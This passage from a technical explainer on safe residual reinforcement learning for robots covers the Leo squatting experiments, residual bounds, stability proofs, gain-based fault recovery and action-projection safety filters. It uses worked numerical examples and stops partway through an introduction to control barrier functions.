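| Base controller alone | 0.93 | 0 | 20.1 |
| CAL, discount factor 0.97 | 0.56 | 2.5 | 10.4 |
| CAL, discount factor 0.99 | 0.54 | 3.9 | 13.2 |
| MPML | 0.54 | 3.2 | 4.3 |

Small differences between the learner's objective and the base controller's affected performance. With a discount factor of 0.97, a reward loses half its weight in about three-quarters of a second, while the base controller weights every moment of its one-second plan equally. In the frictionless simulation, where there was nothing to correct, this version of CAL made Leo perform slightly worse. With the factor raised to 0.99, Leo completed more squats than the base controller achieves without friction. Koryakovskiy and colleagues believe the learner had learned that the target switches as soon as the robot comes within a centimetre of it, which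 lets Leo turn round early. The base controller's model does not include this rule. MPML is unlikely to learn such a shortcut because any departure from the predicted movement lowers its reward.

### Falls in simulation, hours on the robot

To measure this protection, Koryakovskiy and colleagues raised the exploration noise σ in steps up to 0.25. At each level, they counted falls and violations of the base controller's limits over a million time steps, or about nine hours of simulated time. With the base controller, Leo never fell under either reward, and violations appeared only above σ = 0.1. Leo did fall when the same algorithm learned without a base controller, and the researchers plotted those falls in units of ten thousand. Falls and violations were fewest at σ = 0.02, because the algorithm learned too slowly with less noise and Leo became more likely to fall with more.

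The comparison is somewhat unfair to learning alone, which needed about a hundred times as many steps to master the task. A count that stops after a million steps therefore covers only the early period, when it performs worst. The plate also made falls less likely for every method. A free-standing robot starts to fall when its centre of mass moves beyond its toes, but Leo's feet could not tip. This may be why the robot stayed up even at noise levels where it broke the balance rule.

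For the real robot, the researchers chose MPML, which had learned almost twice as fast as CAL. They set σ to 0.01, a tenth of the level at which violations began in simulation. In all three runs, Leo reached a stable squatting cycle within 7.25 hours without falling or damaging its motors. It then averaged 3.3 squats in 15 seconds. The residual added positive voltage on the way up and negative voltage on the way down, as would be expected if it were compensating for friction. Friction also changes as the motors warm up, so the state included the temperature of the knee motors. The first two runs took longer because the motors heated beyond 40 °C and the learner had to explore again under the new conditions.

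The evidence that the base controller prevented the falls comes from the simulation. The real Leo went seven hours without damage, which is striking given its history, but squatting on a plate involves no footsteps, and there was no hardware run without the base controller for comparison.

The voltages on the real robot also oscillated far more than the base controller's would have on a frictionless robot. Koryakovskiy and colleagues suspect two causes. The first is that friction drops as soon as a joint starts to move, so a slight extra push from exploration can carry the joint too far by the next measurement, and the base controller then pushes it back. The second is a delay of about 13 milliseconds between a measurement and the motor's response. The researchers could not tell how much of the oscillation came from the base controller's counter-reaction. If much of it did, the counter-reaction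 that kept Leo upright may also have shortened the life of its gears somewhat. They report no measurement of gear fatigue for these runs.

Another weakness of predictive control as protection is that the best plan often lies at the edge of its constraints, where a small disturbance is enough to violate them. This did no harm on Leo, but it could on other robots.

The researchers say that they "do not guarantee safe learning", though the method can be safe in practice. In the thesis that includes this work, Koryakovskiy suggests proving that the base controller can recover from any disturbance by the learner in a single step. That would stop errors from accumulating, but the robot would still have to survive that step. Such a proof needs a limit on the size of the disturbance, and *Adaptive control of a mechatronic system using constrained residual reinforcement learning* (2021) bases its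 method on such a limit.

### When the base controller cancels useful corrections

If the base controller reacts to exploration as a disturbance, it also reacts to a good correction as a disturbance. *Optimizing Cascaded Control of Mechatronic Systems through Constrained Residual Reinforcement Learning* (Ghent University, 2023) describes the resulting dilemma. An engineer who tunes a base controller for residual learning must make sure that it does not amplify the learner's random actions beyond a safe level. But if the controller filters them out completely, the learner can only find out that its actions make no difference. Strong filtering also removes the residual's benefit after training.

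This problem is worse when the residual has to move the robot away from the base controller's target. On Leo, the residual helped the joints reach the base controller's target positions, so the two did not need to work against each other. In an assembly task, however, if the hole is a centimetre to the left of its programmed position, a useful residual has to hold the arm a centimetre away from the base controller's target while the base controller continuously pushes it back.

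In the one-joint example, suppose the best angle is 1 degree and the base controller's target is still 0. To hold the joint at 1 degree, the residual has to supply a constant 0.4 if c = 0.4, or 0.9 if c = 0.9. Many industrial controllers also have an *integral term*, which adds up the remaining error over time and increases the command until no error is left. Against such a controller, a steady residual has no lasting effect. To keep the joint at 1 degree, the residual would have to grow at every step until it reached a limit. This is also a hazard, because by then the two commands may be large and nearly equal and opposite. If the learner suddenly changes its output, the residual no longer cancels the base controller's accumulated command, which jerks the arm back.

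An integral term also makes the base command depend on past errors, so the same state can produce different commands. Koryakovskiy and colleagues prove that standard learning methods can still work with some randomness in the base controller's response, as long as its distribution stays the same, but an accumulated error makes that distribution change. The Ghent researchers therefore give the learner the base command as an additional input.

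One way to avoid the conflict is to give the learner a separate goal that does not interfere with the base controller's. In MPML, that goal is to make the robot move as the base controller's model predicts. *Stability-aware Residual Reinforcement Learning Framework for Robotic Manipulator Disturbance Compensation* (2026) takes a similar approach with a robot arm. Its base system includes a *disturbance observer*, which estimates outside forces from the difference between the expected and actual motion so that the controller can cancel them. The learned policy estimates the part of the disturbance that the observer's model cannot capture, and a limit that varies with the state keeps the tracking error within a proven range. After training in simulation, the method reduced the tracking error of a real six-joint arm by 27.8%, and by 38.0% when the arm's base vibrated, which had not happened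 in training. Because the learner improves the disturbance rejection, a better residual leaves less for the base controller to correct. However, the learner only helps the robot follow the existing plan and does not look for a better one.

### Fast noise and slow corrections

A base controller can also treat the learner's useful and harmful outputs differently if they change at different speeds. Exploration noise often changes direction from one step to the next, while a useful correction usually lasts longer. On Leo, for example, the friction compensation kept the same sign for roughly two seconds at a time, or about sixty steps. The ideal base controller would suppress the fast-changing part of the residual and let the slow-changing part through.

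Engineers describe this with a *sensitivity function*, which states how strongly a disturbance of each frequency shows up in the robot's movement. A value of 2 means that a push of size 1 at that frequency moves the output by 2. If P is the robot's response to a command and C is the controller's response to an error, the output x depends on the target x* and the residual d as follows:

x = T x* + S d, with S = P / (1 + PC) and T = SC

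Most textbooks define the sensitivity function as 1 / (1 + PC) and apply it to a disturbance added directly to the output. A residual is added to the command instead, so its effect also passes through the robot's response P. For a robot with several joints, S and T are matrices, and engineers look at the largest amplification that any combination of joint commands can produce.

The table illustrates the two functions for the one-joint example. It shows how far the joint moves when the residual or the target changes by 1 degree, either steadily or with a sign that flips at every step.

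| Share of error removed per step | Steady residual | Alternating residual | Steady target change | Alternating target change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 2.5 | 0.63 | 1.0 | 0.25 |
| 90% | 1.1 | 0.91 | 1.0 | 0.82 |

With the weaker controller, a steady residual moves the joint four times as far as an alternating one, while with the stronger controller the two have nearly the same effect. The stronger controller therefore weakens the slow corrections that the learner needs, and it lets slightly more of the fastest noise through. It still keeps the joint closer to its target under independent random pushes, which mix all frequencies, with a typical error of 1.0 degree instead of 1.25. Making this controller stronger thus adds a little protection but greatly reduces what the learner can achieve.

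*Optimizing Cascaded Control of Mechatronic Systems through Constrained Residual Reinforcement Learning* bases a design rule on this. S should be small at high frequencies and about as large as T at low frequencies, where T is close to 1 in a controller that follows its target well. Engineers usually make S as small as possible at low frequencies instead, because many outside disturbances, such as a heavier load, change slowly. A controller tuned for residual learning therefore resists these disturbances less well, and the learner has to make up for it.

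The rule also affects the choice of exploration noise. Smooth noise puts less stress on the gears, but it acts more like the steady residual in the table. With the weaker controller, very slow noise moves the joint up to four times as far as alternating noise of the same size. The noise in the Leo squatting experiments was between these two types. Half of each push carried over to the next step, so most of it was gone after a tenth of a second.

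The Ghent researchers call their principles "still far from practical". Their analysis assumes a linear system, in which doubling the push doubles the movement, and they expect it to apply only to systems that are close to linear. A foot striking the ground or a peg jamming in a hole breaks this assumption abruptly. Their experiments, on a simulated vehicle drivetrain, test other parts of the method, not this tuning rule.

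### Correcting the target or the measurement

Another solution is for the learner to add its correction to the target instead of the motor command. The table shows that a steady change to the target moves the joint by the full amount with either controller, because controllers are designed to follow their targets. The base controller then helps carry out the correction, and it can strongly resist outside disturbances without cancelling the learner's corrections.

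Many robots already have a suitable place for such a correction because their controllers are nested. For example, an outer controller turns a position error into a target speed, and an inner controller turns the speed error into a voltage. Adding a residual to the outer controller's output changes the inner controller's target. Johannink and colleagues used a setup that was partly like this, since in simulation the summed command went to a position controller rather than directly to the motors. The Ghent analysis recommends that inner controllers follow their targets closely so that they do not filter out residuals from the level above.

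*SwingRL* (2026) uses this arrangement for lifting loads on a cable. Its base controller moves the load towards its goal, damps the swinging and lowers the load depending on how well it is aligned. The residual joins the controller's internal target velocity before the last stage of processing:

executed action = G(base target velocity + residual)

G stands for the operations that hold back, cap and smooth the command. The learner's correction therefore passes through the same restrictions as the base controller's command. The learner also receives the command that G would output for the base controller alone, so it can base its correction on what the robot would actually have been told to do.

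*Residual feedback learning*, a variant for contact tasks such as pushing a peg into a hole, changes the measurement instead. The learner adds an offset δ to the position that the base controller receives:

executed action = π(s + δ)

If a joint is at its target of 0 degrees and the learner adds an offset of −1 degree to the position reading, the base controller receives a reading of −1 and moves the joint up until the reading is 0. The joint is then at 1 degree, and the controller registers no error. This works even if the controller has an integral term, which would cancel a steady residual added to the motor command. In control theory, the offset is a deliberate measurement error. *Physical AI* notes that measurement noise reaches the output through −T, where T is the system's response to its target, so the offset has the same effect as changing the target in the opposite direction. The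 offset can also allow a supervising program to continue if it waits for the arm to reach its programmed position before starting the next movement. With an ordinary residual, such a program may report an error because the arm has moved away from that position.

The method works poorly when the robot needs quick movements. Controllers usually smooth their measurements and outputs, so they would filter out most of the shaking that can free a jammed peg. A hybrid version therefore lets the learner change both signals, with an offset for larger movements and a direct residual for quick ones:

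executed action = π(s + δ) + f(s)

Changing the measurement also weakens the protection in a way that an ordinary residual does not. The base controller still corrects disturbances, but around a false position. If it normally brakes the arm 5 centimetres above a table and the offset makes the arm appear 2 centimetres higher than it is, the braking starts only 3 centimetres above the table. Any safety rule that has to hold during training therefore needs the true measurement, even if the base controller receives the altered one.

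## Limiting how much the learner may change

A feedback controller can only cancel disturbances that are small compared with its own response, and an unlimited residual can exceed that response. A residual bound prevents this by capping the size of the correction. Engineers who know how the robot responds to commands can then calculate the largest error the learner could cause, even if it picked the worst allowed correction at every step. This calculation does not depend on what the network has learned, so it holds from the start of training, when exploration is most random.

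### Absolute and relative bounds

Let u be the base command and π the output of the residual policy, which the network squeezes into the range from −1 to 1. (Earlier formulas used π for the base controller.) An *absolute bound* allows the same size of correction at all times:

executed action = u + βπ

A *relative bound* allows a correction in proportion to the base command:

executed action = u(1 + βπ)

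The number β sets how tight the bound is. With β = 0.2 and commands in newton-metres, the absolute bound lets the learner add or subtract up to 0.2 newton-metres, whatever the base command is. The relative bound lets it raise or lower the base command by up to 20%, which is 1 newton-metre if the base command is 5 and 0.1 if it is 0.5.

Exploration noise scales in the same way if the training program adds it before applying the bound. Under an absolute bound, the random pushes are as large when the arm is resting as when it is accelerating, whereas under a relative bound they are largest when the base controller's commands are large and vanish when those commands are zero. As long as β is below 1, a relative bound also stops the learner from reversing a base command, so the learner can weaken the braking of a joint but not turn it into acceleration.

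Under a relative bound, however, the learner has no influence when the base command is zero. If an arm has reached its programmed position but the hole is a centimetre to the left, the base controller may output a zero command, and the arm stays put whatever the residual policy outputs. A relative bound also makes sense only where a zero command means "do nothing", as with a torque. If the command is a target angle, zero is an arbitrary point on the joint's scale, so the learner would have no freedom at 0 degrees and a lot at 90.

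Some scale factors, like the 0.1 on the MIT Humanoid, can be mistaken for bounds. In *From Imitation to Refinement* (2024), a paper on precise assembly, one standard deviation of the residual's noise corresponds to a correction of 0.1, in a command range from −1 to 1. Normally distributed noise exceeds one standard deviation about a third of the time, so corrections larger than 0.1 would be common without a separate cap.

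### The largest error a bounded learner can cause

Suppose x is the distance of a joint from its target and that, without control, the distance grows by 10% per time step, as it does for a pole that tips further the more it leans. The base controller commands u = −0.6x and the learner adds a residual r:

x(t+1) = 1.1x(t) + u(t) + r(t) = 0.5x(t) + r(t)

The base controller alone halves the error at every step. If the residual can be at most 0.1 in either direction, the worst learner is one that always pushes outward at full strength. Starting from an error of 1, the joint then moves to 0.6, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.25. The error stops shrinking where the halving and the push balance, at

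0.1 / (1 − 0.5) = 0.2

A joint that starts on target never gets further away than this. An engineer would usually start with the distance at which the joint hits something and calculate the largest safe residual from it. If that distance is 0.5, the largest safe residual is 0.5 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.25.

With a weaker base controller, u = −0.2x, nine-tenths of the error remains after each step. The same residual of 0.1 can then drive the joint to 0.1 / (1 − 0.9) = 1.0, five times as far. A value of β taken from another robot is therefore a poor guide to safety unless the base controller is just as strong.

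For a relative bound, the first system becomes

x(t+1) = (0.5 − 0.6βπ) x(t)

The worst output is π = −1, which weakens the base controller as much as the bound allows. A fraction 0.5 + 0.6β of the error then remains after each step, so the error shrinks only if β is below 5/6. At β = 0.2, between 38% and 62% of the error remains, depending on the policy's output, and the joint always returns to its target. At β = 0.9, a bad residual policy could make the error grow by 4% per step while staying within the bound.

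| | Base u = −0.6x | Base u = −0.2x |
|---|---|---|
| Error left after one step without a residual | 50% | 90% |
| Largest final error with a residual of up to 0.1 | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| Largest residual that keeps the error within 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| Limit on β for a relative bound | 5/6 | 1/2 |

The relative bound looks safer here because the error falls to zero, but it allows the joint to rest only at the programmed target. If that target is wrong, the absolute bound is useful because it lets the learner hold the joint anywhere up to 0.2 from the target.

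These figures assume an exact model of the joint, and they can change a lot if the model is slightly off. If the error grows by 30% per step instead of 10%, the stronger base controller leaves 70% of the error after each step. The final error rises from 0.2 to 0.33, and the relative bound has to stay below 1/2. If the error grows by 60% or more, the base controller cannot hold the joint even without a learner. The example also assumes that nothing else pushes the joint. An outside disturbance of up to 0.05 would add to the residual and raise the final error from 0.2 to 0.3. The motor must also be able to deliver every command, because a motor at its limit cannot push back harder.

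A bound on the size of the residual also does not limit how often it changes direction. If r flips between +0.1 and −0.1 at every step, the joint stays within 0.07 of its target, which is an excellent position error, but the executed command swings between +0.14 and −0.14. Meijdam's bench tests linked this kind of constant torque reversal to faster gear wear. Protecting the gears requires a second limit, on how much the command may change from one step to the next.

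### A stability proof and a simulated drivetrain

Real machines have more than one joint and do not follow such simple equations. *Adaptive control of a mechatronic system using constrained residual reinforcement learning* proves stability for a broad class of motor-driven machines with a bounded residual. The proof builds on Lyapunov theory, in which one shows stability by finding a quantity that is zero at the target, positive everywhere else, and falling over time, like the energy of a pendulum slowed by friction. In the joint example, x² is such a quantity. With a relative bound of 0.2, each step reduces x² to at most 0.62², or about 38%, of its previous value, whatever the learner does.

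The same work tested the method on a physical slider-crank, the mechanism that links a piston to a rotating shaft. According to *Optimizing Cascaded Control of Mechatronic Systems through Constrained Residual Reinforcement Learning*, relative bounds led to a greater improvement after training than absolute bounds did, for the same loss of performance during training. The Ghent researchers attribute this to the size of an absolute bound, which can be negligible next to a large command and overwhelming next to a small one. They add that a relative bound will not suit every application, because it may rule out the best command.

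A stability proof shows that the robot will not drift or oscillate out of control, but it does not guarantee safety, because a stable arm can still hit a table within its permitted range of error.

The Ghent researchers' own experiment, from 2023, used a detailed simulation of a vehicle drivetrain with two electric motors. Its nested base controllers consist of a speed controller that sets the total torque, a second controller that divides the torque between the motors, and a controller for each motor's magnetic flux. Every 1.5 seconds, the learner could change each of these four outputs by up to 20%. It trained on five and a half hours of simulated driving, with speed error as its only measure of success, and the researchers tested it on another hour. Over 20 runs, the average speed error was 14.7% lower than with the base controllers alone, and performance fell only slightly during training.

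The same bound gave much worse results with a different learner. When the researchers put a separate learner on each of the four controllers and trained them all at once, the average improvement was 0.5%, and performance fell further during training. Each learner had to adjust to a machine that the other three kept changing. Training them one after another raised the improvement to 10.9%. The best version used a single network that contained copies of the base controllers, so it could compute how a correction at one level would change the base command at the next. Without these copies, the single network's average improvement was only 1.1%.

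Nested bounds can also multiply. If one correction may raise the total torque by 20% and another may raise one motor's share by 20%, that motor's torque can rise by 44% unless the base controllers adjust the split in response. To protect a particular motor, an engineer therefore has to calculate the combined effect rather than look only at β.

The researchers also varied β. A wider bound allowed a greater final improvement but a larger loss during training, so they suggest widening it step by step while monitoring the system's performance. Their claim of "safe operation at all times" is based on the speed error, which stayed close to that of the base controllers. In their simulation, they did not test whether the residual overheated a motor or wore out a gear.

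### A bound that depends on the error

A fixed bound has to be safe at the worst moment, so it is often tighter than necessary. In *Stability-aware Residual Reinforcement Learning Framework for Robotic Manipulator Disturbance Compensation*, Kim, Kwon and colleagues recalculate the bound fifty times a second from the arm's current error.

The joint example shows the idea. At an error of size |x|, the base controller removes 0.5|x| in one step, so pushes that add up to no more than 0.5|x| cannot make the error larger. Suppose outside disturbances can push by up to 0.1. The engineer reserves that amount for them and gives the learner the rest:

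allowed residual = 0.5|x| − 0.1

The learner may push by up to 0.4 when the error is 1, and by up to 0.05 when the error is 0.3. When the error is 0.2 or less, it may not act at all. The learner gets more freedom further from the target because the base controller also pulls harder there.

For a six-joint arm the calculation is similar, but x now stands for twelve numbers, the angle and speed errors of all the joints, and ‖x‖ for their overall size:

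1. The base controller uses model predictive control. Let V be the cost of its best plan. It is zero when the arm is exactly on its path and rises with the error, so it can play the part that x² played above.
2. Without disturbances, the base controller lowers V by at least c‖x‖² per step, where c is a constant that measures how strongly it pulls the arm back.
3. A disturbance of size d raises V by at most kd, where k is a second constant. Only the part of the disturbance that the arm's disturbance observer has failed to cancel counts here. The total change in V is therefore at most −c‖x‖² + kd. Engineers call this property *input-to-state stability*, which means that a limited disturbance can only cause a limited error.
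4. The engineer chooses a radius R within which the error should settle. At that radius, the base controller can just offset a disturbance of cR²/k. This is the reserved budget for disturbances that do not come from the learner.
5. The learner gets what is left, ρ = (c/k)(‖x‖² − R²), or nothing if the error is already within R.
6. If the residual policy asks for more than ρ, the program shortens the correction to ρ but keeps the ratio between the joints, so the correction still points in the same direction.

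The reserve and the learner's share add up to c‖x‖²/k, the largest disturbance the base controller can offset at that moment, so V cannot rise even if the learner pushes in the worst direction.

This is slightly weaker than it sounds, because V can also stay constant instead of falling. In the joint example, an outside push of 0.1 and a residual of 0.4 would hold the joint at an error of 1 forever. Limiting the learner to 90% of its share would solve this, since the error would then fall towards 0.2 even under the worst pushes.

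A bigger difficulty is that the exact bound leaves the learner almost nothing. Kim and colleagues estimated c at 9.65 and k at 2.02, and set R to 0.05. At an error of 0.1, the learner may then use about 0.04 newton-metres, while the disturbances it should cancel reach whole newton-metres. They therefore multiplied the bound by 3.5 and capped it at 3 newton-metres. By their own formula, the error that the proof allows becomes

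√(R² + 3k/c) ≈ 0.79

instead of 0.05. If all of the error were in the angle of one joint, that would be about 45 degrees instead of 3. Even this figure assumes that the remaining outside disturbance stays within its reserve, which comes to only 0.012 newton-metres. With a disturbance of 1 newton-metre, the same reasoning gives an error of about 0.9. A person standing next to the arm could not rely on the proof alone.

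The constants add further uncertainty. Kim and colleagues took them from simulated steps, using the 10th percentile for the pull and the 90th for the sensitivity, so some steps were less favourable than the constants imply. The proof also applies only where the planner's cost behaves smoothly, and they assume that such a region exists without working out its size.

The simulated tests are more encouraging than the formula. Kim and colleagues replaced the trained policy with one that always pushed in the same direction as the disturbance, as hard as it was allowed to. The error grew strongly without the bound but stayed within the theoretical limit with it. The bound also helped during training. In one run without it, the reward collapsed and took tens of training rounds to recover, while the run with the bound had no such collapse and ended with a smaller error. By cutting off the most extreme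 exploration, the bound seems to have removed misleading experience as well as danger.

All of this training took place in simulation, and only the finished policy ran on the physical arm, so the hardware was never subjected to exploration. The 27.8% error reduction on that arm was from 25.7 to 18.5 millimetres, on a circular path with shaking torques and a 500-gram weight. On a figure of eight, the reduction was 16.7%. The 38.0% reduction with a vibrating base was from 16.1 to 10.0 millimetres. These figures compare the arm with and without a residual. They do not show what the bound contributed, because there was no hardware run with an unbounded residual.

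### Giving the residual more authority after a fault

A bound can also depend on the robot's recent performance instead of its current error. Two methods from 2026 do this for robots whose motors weaken or whose surroundings change after training. Both use a fixed, learned policy as the base controller and a residual that adapts while the robot works, using measured errors rather than random actions. The results therefore show how a correction can interfere with a good controller, but not how much exploration a bound can make safe.

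The earlier method comes from Jayasinghe, Gontero and colleagues (2026), in *Cerebellar-Inspired Residual Control for Fault Recovery*. A gain g multiplies the residual. It rises by a fixed amount at each step where the average recent reward is clearly below its best level, and otherwise decays towards zero:

g(t+1) = g(t) + (fixed increase if reward is low) − λg(t)

A healthy robot thus ends up running on its original policy alone. The program also limits each joint's correction to 0.15 and suppresses the whole correction if, taken over all joints, it points against the base command. In simulation, a humanoid with weakened leg motors earned an average return of 13,981 with this residual and 8,168 without it, although both figures varied widely between runs. At some of the most severe faults, the damaged robot did worse with the residual than with its original policy alone. Jayasinghe and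 colleagues give no formal guarantee of stability.

The team's later method, the Stability Alignment Gate, compares the signs of the base command and the correction for each joint and shrinks the correction where they disagree. In the example with u = −0.6x, the learner could hold the joint up to 0.2 off target, and halving every outward correction would reduce that to 0.1.

Jayasinghe, Gontero and colleagues (2026), in *Stability-Aligned Residual Adaptation for Rapid Recovery from Dynamics Shifts*, added the parts of the gate one at a time. They tested a simulated four-legged Go1 robot whose friction with the ground suddenly rose to 2.1 times its normal value. The table shows the average number of steps the robot took to regain half of the reward it had lost, over 30 trials that each ended 4,500 steps after the change.

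| Residual | Steps to recover |
|---|---|
| None | 4,500 or more |
| Unrestricted | 4,500 or more |
| With a size bound | 3,834 |
| Also shrinking corrections that oppose the base command | 448 |
| Also gaining authority when performance drops | 409 |
| Also amplifying corrections for joints with lasting errors | 189 |

Limiting only the size of the correction helped a little, while restricting its direction cut the recovery time by almost 90%. Restricting the direction does not always matter this much, since a version with a much larger network recovered in 777 steps with only the size limit. The drop from 448 to 409 is well within the variation between trials.

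The direction rule depends on the base command still pointing the right way after the change. The MIT Humanoid's footfalls improved where the residual worked against the base controller, and a gate that removed all opposition would have undone that improvement. This is a reason to prefer the later method's milder rule, but that rule still applies to each joint separately. In a robot whose joints move together, a correction may need to oppose one joint's command to support another's.

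On a physical ViperX arm with simulated motor weakness, the gate reduced the average recovery time from 498 steps to 401 (19.5%). Each condition had ten trials, and individual times typically varied by around 200 steps, so this is weak evidence. In simulation, the gate helped the Go1 recover faster from moderate changes but did not extend the range of changes it could survive. Jayasinghe and colleagues prove that the gate never increases the part of the correction that opposes the base command, but this does not prove that the robot stays stable.

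Giving the residual more authority when performance drops makes sense if a fault caused the drop. During training, however, the learner may be the cause, and the same rule would then give a harmful residual more authority, with only the hard limit to stop it. A training program should normally respond to a sudden drop by tightening the bound, at least until someone has found the cause.

### Choosing and widening a bound

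An engineer can begin with the damage to be avoided and work backwards. In the joint example, a collision at 0.5 gave a largest residual of 0.25. If the model may be wrong, so that the error could grow by 30% per step, and outside disturbances can reach 0.05, the allowance falls to

0.5 × (1 − 0.7) − 0.05 = 0.10

Tests of the existing controller can provide the data for calculating the limit. Running the controller without the learner shows how large ordinary disturbances are, and giving the robot small pushes shows how quickly the controller corrects them. Each joint needs its own limit, because a torque that hardly moves a hip may break a wrist.

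Many published bounds on the residual are tuned, usually for task success, so they don't indicate what a gearbox can withstand. Ma and colleagues describe about 0.1 as typical when the base is a learned policy. *Accelerating Residual Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty Estimation* tests *Policy Decorator* (2024), a method that keeps the residual within a fixed range, and lists trial values from 0.05 to 0.5 for different simulated tasks.

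The bound on corrections can be too tight. Ma and colleagues point out that a small correction barely changes the summed action, so the critic cannot easily distinguish good corrections from bad ones. The robot may then train longer and learn little while its parts keep wearing.

The width of the bound may affect success less than the amount of noise that reaches the motors. *From Imitation to Refinement* calls its factor of 0.1 "somewhat arbitrary" and compares it with factors from 0.01 to 1.0, adjusting the noise so that the executed exploration was equally large at the start of each run. Performance was very similar throughout, although the paper suggests that training could become less stable in harder tasks. If several bounds allow the same success, the smallest is best for the hardware because it limits the harm a bad update can do.

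The Ghent researchers advise widening the bound gradually during training, and work on a related method gives this advice some support. Daneshmand and colleagues trained a simulated four-legged robot with a recovery controller that intervened when necessary, and varied how quickly they enlarged the radius allowed to the learner. This radius is not a residual bound, but widening either one involves choosing how fast to give the learner more freedom.

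| How the radius grew | Falls | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Steadily | 1,058 | 2,938 |
| Quickly at first, then more slowly | 1,120 | 3,055 |
| In four jumps | 5,796 | 1,601 |
| Full size from the start | 30,305 | 305 |

The differences between the first two schedules are within the variation between runs. Raising the limit in four large jumps caused more than five times as many falls as raising it steadily. Full freedom from the start caused almost thirty times as many falls as the steady increase, and the robot learned very little. Caution early in training did not reduce the robot's later performance.

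Widening a residual bound is also hazardous if β scales the network's output, because corrections grow immediately, before the network has learned anything new. If the network outputs 0.5, for example, raising β from 0.1 to 0.2 doubles the correction from 0.05 to 0.1. The program can avoid this jump by keeping the scale fixed and widening a separate cap. It should also store corrections in physical units, because otherwise a stored output of 0.5 would represent a different torque after β changes.

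*SUN* (2026), which trains robot policies with the help of written task programs, includes rules for when to change the residual's limits. The rules reserve tightening for clear trouble, such as a collapse in the success rate or unstable behaviour, and apply it mainly to the directions of movement that probably caused the trouble. If success is low and rewards are flat but there has been no collapse, they allow slightly larger corrections, up to a hard maximum. If the reward rises while the success rate drops sharply, they tighten the limits, because the learner has probably found a way to earn reward without doing the task.

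A physical robot may still complete every task while one of its gears is wearing out, so a falling success rate is a late warning. Contact forces, motor temperatures and near-falls can reveal trouble sooner. An engineer could widen the bound only after all of these have stayed within their limits for a set period, and restore the previous bound as soon as any of them exceeds its limit.

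## Checking each action before it is executed

A residual bound caps the size of the learner's correction regardless of the robot's position, but close to a limit even a small correction can do harm. Suppose an arm is 2.5 centimetres above a table, each command is a vertical movement in centimetres, and the learner may change it by up to 1. The base controller commands −2, which would leave the arm 0.5 centimetres above the table. If the residual policy outputs −1, the sum is −3 and the arm hits the table. The same residual would be harmless at a height of 10 centimetres, and a residual of +1 would be harmless at either height.

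An engineer could tighten the bound to 0.5, but that would halve the learner's range of corrections everywhere else as well. It could also rule out a correction needed to prevent a collision. If somebody left a book 1.5 centimetres thick on the table, the base command would drive the arm into it unless the residual were at least +1.

A *safety filter* predicts the state that an action would lead to and changes the action only if that state lies outside the safe set. In the example, the predicted height after a movement a is 2.5 + a, so the filter allows movements of −2.5 or more and replaces −3. It would also catch the base controller's mistake with the book if its measurements include the book. A filter needs a usable prediction at every step, whereas a residual bound needs a model of the robot only once, when the engineer calculates it. The filter also cannot protect against anything that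 the prediction leaves out.

### Correcting a controller and correcting a learner

Residual learning and safety filtering both pair a learned policy with a component that engineers trust, and descriptions of both speak of "correcting" an action. The corrections go in opposite directions. In residual learning, the learner corrects a trusted controller. With a safety filter F, a trusted component corrects the learner:

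executed action = F(state, learner's action)

The learner's output comes last in residual learning, which is why an unlimited residual can cancel the base command. With a filter the trusted part comes last, and the learner cannot override it. Many filtered learners have no base controller at all and start from random behaviour, so they may be safe and useless at the same time. An engineer can combine the two arrangements:

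executed action = F(state, base command + residual)

The filter has to check the sum of the base controller's action and the learned residual. If the robot is 2.5 centimetres above the table, moving down by 2 centimetres or by 1 centimetre is safe, but adding the two movements would make it hit the table.

### The smallest change that is safe

Once a filter has found an action unsafe, it needs a replacement. It could stop the robot, but an abrupt stop can topple a walking machine, and it throws away whatever was good about the proposal. *Action projection* picks the safe action closest to the proposed one:

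minimise ½‖a − a_proposed‖², subject to s(state, a) ≤ 0

The function s is positive when the action would break a limit. For the arm, s is −(2.5 + a). The program chooses the permitted movement that minimises half the squared distance from the proposal. For a proposal of −3, that movement is −2.5, which gives ½ × 0.5² = 0.125. A movement of −2 would also be safe, but it gives 0.5. If s is linear in the action, the problem is a *quadratic programme*, which computers solve quickly and reliably.

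With a single linear constraint, b·a ≤ c, no solver is necessary, because the answer is a formula:

a_safe = a_proposed − [max(0, b·a_proposed − c) / ‖b‖²] b

The vector b lists how strongly each joint's command affects the constraint. For two joints with b = (1, 2), c = 2 and a proposed action of (2, 1), the left side of the constraint is 1 × 2 + 2 × 1 = 4, which exceeds the limit by 2. Dividing this excess by ‖b‖² = 5 gives 0.4, so the safe action is (2, 1) − 0.4 × (1, 2) = (1.6, 0.2). The second joint's command changes twice as much because it affects the constraint twice as strongly.

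Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*, put this formula on top of a policy network as a "safety layer". They did not assume that anyone could write down b. A second network learned it from recorded experience, by predicting how a safety signal, such as the distance to a wall, would change in one step:

next signal ≈ current signal + g(state)·action

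The network's output g replaces b. The formula holds only if at most one constraint matters at a time, which is a reasonable assumption when one obstacle is nearest. In a corner, a correction away from one wall could push the robot into the other. Dalal and colleagues report that corners caused no problems in their simulations, and they suggest treating the smaller of the two distances as a single signal where constraints meet.

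They also report that the learner never violated a constraint during training. This excludes the earlier data collection, in which the simulated object took random actions for 1,000 episodes per task, and an episode ended when it broke a constraint. On a physical robot, those violations would cause the damage that the layer is supposed to prevent. The data could come from a working controller instead, but a careful controller seldom goes near the limits, so the model would have the fewest examples where its predictions matter most.

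### Braking before the limit

A filter that looks only one step ahead may intervene too late. Suppose the arm is 5 centimetres above the table and descending at 4 centimetres per step, and its motors can change that speed by at most 1 per step. If the arm keeps its speed, its next height is 1 centimetre, which is still inside the safe set, so the filter does nothing. At the following step the arm must descend at least 3 centimetres, so it hits the table. The arm needs 3 + 2 + 1 = 6 centimetres to stop, so the collision was already unavoidable at a height of 5.

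Dalal and colleagues dealt with inertia by adding a margin to each distance. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) uses a stricter definition, under which an action is safe only if some sequence of actions can keep the robot within its limits from then on. At 5 centimetres and full speed, no action meets that condition. The filter must therefore keep the robot in a smaller part of the safe set, from which it can always stay within its limits. Finding that region for a robot with many joints is usually the hard part of building a filter.

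*Control barrier functions* are a common way to describe it. An engineer chooses a function h that is positive inside the region and zero at its edge, then requires

(rate of change of h) + βh ≥ 0

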